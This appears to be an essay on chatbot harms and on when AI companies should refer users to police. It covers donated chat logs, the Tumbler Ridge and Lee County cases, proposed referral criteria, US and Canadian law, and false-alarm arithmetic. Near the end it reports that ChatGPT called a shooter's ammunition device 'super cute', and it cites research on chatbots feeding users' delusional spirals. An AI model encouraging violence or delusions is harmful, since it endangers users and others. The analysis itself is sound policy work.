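Users who hand over their own logs may be the best source of evidence on harms that nobody predicted. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore and colleagues (2026) studied 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Their logs contained more than 390,000 messages, so the researchers could follow how both sides of a conversation changed over a long period, which no count or short incident report would reveal. The study is strong evidence of what can happen, but it can't show how common such harm is, because many of the participants came from a support group.

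The WildChat project gathered a larger collection, about a million conversations, by offering free access to a chatbot in return for consent to share them. Anthropic argues that public data sets of this kind lean towards casual use. This is plausible because people who know that strangers will read their chats have an obvious reason to discuss private matters, such as their marriages, elsewhere. Anthropic has an interest in researchers preferring its own tool, but its criticism applies well to the methotrexate case, where a patient would probably have asked her question in the chatbot she already used.

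Users' donations of chat logs would work better after a harm has occurred. A hospital could ask a patient with an unexplained overdose whether she had consulted a chatbot and, if so, whether she would share that part of the log. European data protection law generally entitles her to export the log herself, and she could send only the exchange about the dose. If she sent the whole log and it mentioned her husband, her consent wouldn't cover him, and the researchers would have to remove the details about him before anyone else read it.

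## When a company should report a user to the police

Unlike an incident report, a police referral has to identify the user. It concerns what she wrote rather than what the chatbot did, and it can lead to her imprisonment.

An innocent log can look like evidence of a crime. Suppose the woman with arthritis, writing about leaving her husband, had said she could kill him. Her log also contains questions about the dose of a drug that is poisonous in excess and about combining it with alcohol. Software that screens for threats might well flag a possible poisoning.

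### Tumbler Ridge and Lee County

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems repeatedly flagged conversations about gun violence on Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026) recounts that employees debated whether to tell Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account but didn't alert the police, later explaining that it had found no credible and imminent plan. Van Rootselaar opened another account, and in February 2026 she killed eight people, six of them at a school.

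Later that month, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had made its criteria for police referrals more flexible and would refer the banned account if it found the account today. A user would no longer have to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to be referred. BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* reports that the justice minister had threatened legislation unless the company changed its approach quickly. In March, the AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI to recheck every message it had flagged in the past year, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026). Sam Altman later apologised to the town for not alerting police.

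Nobody can know whether police would have stopped the shooter. A company can also easily write a rule that catches an attacker it already knows about. A harder test of the new rule is how many harmless accounts it also catches, and the recheck Solomon wanted could have given a first estimate of that number.

The Florida case raises the opposite worry. On 26 September 2026 a woman allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the next day she wrote that she had a new gun. *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitoring flagged the messages and that its review team contacted law enforcement. Deputies arrested the woman at home without incident. According to the sheriff, she said she used AI like a "diary". *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the charge as a second-degree felony, which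 carries up to 15 years in prison in Florida.

The arrest doesn't show that she would have attacked anyone, and prosecutors don't have to prove that she would have. Florida's statute punishes the written threat itself, if the writer sends it in a way that lets another person view it. Her lawyer could argue that she was writing to a machine, but prosecutors could answer that the company's staff were able to read her messages and did so.

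### Eight tests for a referral

Cheon and colleagues divide the path from a chat to a prosecution into five stages: the conversation, detection by software, review by staff, referral to police, and later use by prosecutors and courts. In Florida, the messages went through the first four stages within days, and the felony charge began the fifth. The researchers argue that each stage needs its own justification because the purpose changes. Preventing a shooting may justify telling the police, but not necessarily punishing someone for what she typed.

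One proposal sets out eight criteria for referring a user to the police, drawing partly on HIPAA, the Stored Communications Act and California's rules for psychotherapists. A referral that fails a "required" criterion can't be justified. A referral can fail a "presumptive" criterion only under a narrow exception that the company has published in advance. "Recommended" criteria add protection but aren't essential.

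| Criterion | Strength | What the six companies' documents disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Serious danger to life or physical safety | Required | Only OpenAI limits referral to this |
| The harm is imminent | Presumptive | Only OpenAI requires it |
| An identifiable person, place or group is at risk | Presumptive | No company requires it |
| A person decides from facts in the conversation, and the company publishes which facts count | Required | OpenAI describes human review, but no company publishes the deciding facts |
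| The recipient suits the risk, so self-harm doesn't go to police | Recommended | Only OpenAI excludes self-harm |
| The company hands over only necessary information | Required | Only Microsoft mentions a limit on the amount |
| The state separately controls the use of the chat to punish its author | Recommended | Not assessed, because it depends on the state |
| The company explains its procedure in advance and tells the user after a referral | Required in advance, recommended afterwards | Only OpenAI sets out both procedure and criteria, and no company promises to tell the user afterwards |

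The researchers applied the criteria to 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. Three evaluators made 48 judgements each and at first agreed on 40 of them. After they settled which of a company's documents should take precedence, they reconsidered seven judgements and agreed on 41 of the 48. In every remaining disagreement, two evaluators outvoted the third.

That is good agreement for such vague documents, but all three evaluators helped write the study and followed the same guidelines. The rule about which document takes precedence also matters a great deal, because OpenAI looks much stricter than its rivals only if its safety notice overrides its later privacy policy. The notice limits referrals to imminent and credible risks of harm to others, while the policy allows sharing with governments to protect rights and property. No company states which of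 its documents prevails.

A company's practice can also differ from its policies. Anthropic's published policies don't promise that a person will decide on each referral, but in the Florida case its staff reviewed the messages first. A promise would still help, because users can't rely on a practice that the company may drop without telling anyone.

### What the law allows and requires

The Stored Communications Act has an emergency exception to its limits on disclosure. A provider may tell the authorities if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The exception covers only communications that relate to the emergency, and the provider does not have to use it.

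Whether the Act covers chatbots is unsettled, as the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits showed. If it doesn't, a company's own policy becomes the main limit on disclosure. If it does, some policies look too broad. Anthropic's allows disclosure to prevent serious harm to property, which the Act's emergency exception doesn't cover, so the company would need another ground, such as the user's consent. The Act also lets a provider report content that it came across inadvertently and that appears to concern a crime, but a discovery made by software built to look for threats is hard to describe as inadvertent.

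Apparent child sexual abuse material is the one kind of material that companies must report. When a US provider learns of it on its service, it has to tell the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes reports to police. The duty applies even if no child is in immediate danger. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026. It also lists 28 emergency requests from governments, which aren't referrals because the authorities asked first. Christakis, whom Cheon and colleagues cite, found that companies largely don't disclose the volume and error rate of their referrals.

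The child abuse law requires providers to report what they find but not to search for it. That distinction helps prosecutors because the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government, not by companies acting for their own reasons. If a statute forced a provider to scan every chat for threats, courts might treat the provider as an agent of the state and the scan as a government search without a warrant. A judge could then exclude the messages from a trial, and an attacker might go free.

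The risk is serious but not certain. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests that railways gave their staff under federal rules, but upheld the tests as reasonable. Scanning millions of people's private conversations would be much harder to defend than testing train crews after accidents.

Canada's Bill C-34, as introduced in the House of Commons, also would not require companies to search proactively for harmful content, nor would it directly require them to call the police. Instead, the new Digital Safety Commission would have to issue guidelines on when a company should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and what it should hand over. The guidelines would cover content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This is a lower bar than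 an imminent and credible threat, but the Commission could choose to recommend referral in only some of these cases, and it would have to take privacy into account.

The bill does require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation immediately if a user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to harm herself or to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone. The chatbot must direct her to a suitable crisis service that is available at that moment and lets her talk to a person. No employee has to read the chat, so even a provider that can't see its users' conversations could comply. But she has to agree to use the service, and someone determined to attack would probably decline.

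C-34 would also require each company to give the Commission any criteria it has for notifying police, the number of notifications, and the circumstances of each. The published version would omit the circumstances and anything that could prejudice an investigation. Canadians might therefore learn how often a company notified police, but not whether those notifications were justified.

Canada's justice minister tabled a statement in the House of Commons in October that lists protection from unreasonable search among the rights the proposed Safe Social Media Act affects. Geist (2026), in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, told the heritage committee he was concerned that the bill leaves many issues to later regulations. By 5 December the committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for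 amendments*, 2026). The government has a majority, so it can largely decide which amendments pass.

### Ten attackers among 100 million users

Even excellent software for detecting attackers will mostly flag harmless people, because attackers are so rare. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, ten of whom will commit a serious attack in the next year. Suppose also that the software detects 99% of attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It will probably catch all ten attackers, but it will also flag about 100,000 innocent people. If the company reported every flagged user, police would receive the names of about 270 innocent people a day.

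Suppose instead that staff review every alarm, clear 99% of the innocent people and recognise nine of the ten attackers. Under a stricter rule, the company could refer only users who have named a target, a weapon and a time. The last row of the table shows this case, assuming that three of the attackers and ten innocent people have done so.

| Whom the company refers | Innocent people | Attackers | Chance that a referred person is an attacker |
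|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone the software flags | 100,000 | 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Everyone staff don't clear | 1,000 | 9 | 1 in 112 |
| Only users who have named a target, a weapon and a time | 10 | 3 | About 1 in 4 |

Human review helps a great deal here, but 99% may be optimistic. A reviewer can easily clear a novelist writing a shooting scene, or the methotrexate patient once the reviewer sees her diagnosis. A lonely teenager who describes violent fantasies is much harder to judge, and the reviewer has only the same words that the software flagged. Review also invades privacy, since employees read the conversations of 100,000 innocent people.

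The stricter rule spares nearly all the innocent people but misses seven attackers. The Tumbler Ridge shooter may have been the kind of attacker it would miss, since OpenAI found no imminent plan when it looked. Cheon and colleagues would allow an exception when a conversation reveals concrete preparations, such as obtaining a weapon, and a reviewer confirms real intent to attack, even if the user has named no target or date.

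A chance of one in 112 could justify a police officer checking whether someone owns guns, and perhaps a visit, but not an arrest for planning an attack. Visits carry risks. Marks, cited by Cheon and colleagues, warned that automated detection of suicide risk on social media can lead to confrontations with police and needless hospital stays.

The 1,000 people in the middle row are innocent in the sense that they won't attack anyone, but some of them may have typed a threat. Under a statute like Florida's, a prosecutor might charge them for that alone, so a false alarm about a shooting could still end in a conviction.

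Cheon and colleagues propose a rule modelled on the law that protects addiction-treatment records. A judge would have to approve any use of a referred chat to punish the user for the chat itself, and could ask whether the user had done anything beyond typing. In the Florida case, evidence that the woman had really bought a gun would count against her. Police could still act on the warning to protect people, and prosecutors could use the chat as evidence of other crimes under the ordinary rules. This seems the most valuable of their proposals, because it makes false alarms less harmful without hiding real threats from police.

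### Should referral be a duty?

Cheon and colleagues cite a proposal by Lior for a narrow duty to protect or warn, modelled on the *Tarasoff* ruling about therapists. The company may be the only one that knows about a threat, and the people in danger are the ones harmed if it stays silent. It may also have a reason to stay silent, since a referral invites questions about what its chatbot told the user. The Canadian Press recounts a *Mother Jones* report that ChatGPT used the words "super cute" to describe an ammunition device the Tumbler Ridge shooter had made.

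But a legal duty to report wouldn't necessarily have changed OpenAI's decision. If the law had required companies to report credible and imminent plans, OpenAI could still have said it had found none. The threshold matters more than whether the law makes referral compulsory. A court could punish a company for applying the threshold carelessly, but companies would then probably refer far more people, since the law would penalise them for missing an attacker but not for making a needless referral.

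Reports of child abuse material have already caused this kind of trouble. Cheon and colleagues cite a study by Grossman and others that documented poor-quality reports and overloaded police. Yet the images are usually illegal in themselves and are easier to recognise than an intention to kill. As with injury reports, a duty to report known threats could also discourage companies from looking for them. The evidence on therapists' duty to warn is too uncertain to show whether a similar duty for chatbot companies would save lives.

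The case against any referral starts from the principle that the law shouldn't punish thoughts. People describe acts to a chatbot that they would never commit, and fear of the police may keep some who need help from asking for it. A company could instead warn such users, restrict their accounts and direct them to a crisis service.

These measures suit most of the 100,000 people in the example, but they aren't enough for everyone. OpenAI's ban didn't stop the Tumbler Ridge shooter. Therapists, doctors and lawyers may generally break a confidence to prevent a killing, and it would be strange to hold a chatbot company to stricter secrecy. If an employee has read a specific plan to shoot people tomorrow, failing to report it is very hard to defend. The objection is more convincing as an argument for building chatbots whose operators can't read conversations.

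The argument against police referral is much stronger for self-harm. Suicide isn't a crime in most countries, and some patients hide suicidal thoughts because they fear being forced into hospital. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it wasn't referring such cases to police. In May 2026 it introduced Trusted Contact, which lets a user choose someone for the company to alert if its staff see a serious danger of self-harm. The woman with arthritis, for example, could choose a sister instead of her husband. The alert contains no chat details.

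When a user threatens other people, letting the company decide whether to report within published limits seems better than either a broad duty to report or complete silence. This discretion lets staff weigh the surrounding conversation, which a fixed rule can't account for. But it deserves little trust when users can't see how the company uses it. Anthropic's terms reserve the right to disclose at its "sole discretion", and OpenAI announced its looser criteria only after eight people had died.

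Companies may object that attackers would learn what to avoid from published criteria. Cheon and colleagues want companies to publish the kinds of facts that lead to a referral, such as a target or a weapon, and keep the detection software secret. Some attackers would still leave those facts out, which is a real drawback, but harmless users would learn that an angry sentence alone won't get them reported to the police.

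An outside auditor could then check whether the company follows its own criteria. The auditor should read a sample of the referred conversations to see how often the company reported people without good reason. The auditor should also read some that staff flagged but decided not to refer, because the Tumbler Ridge account would have been among them.
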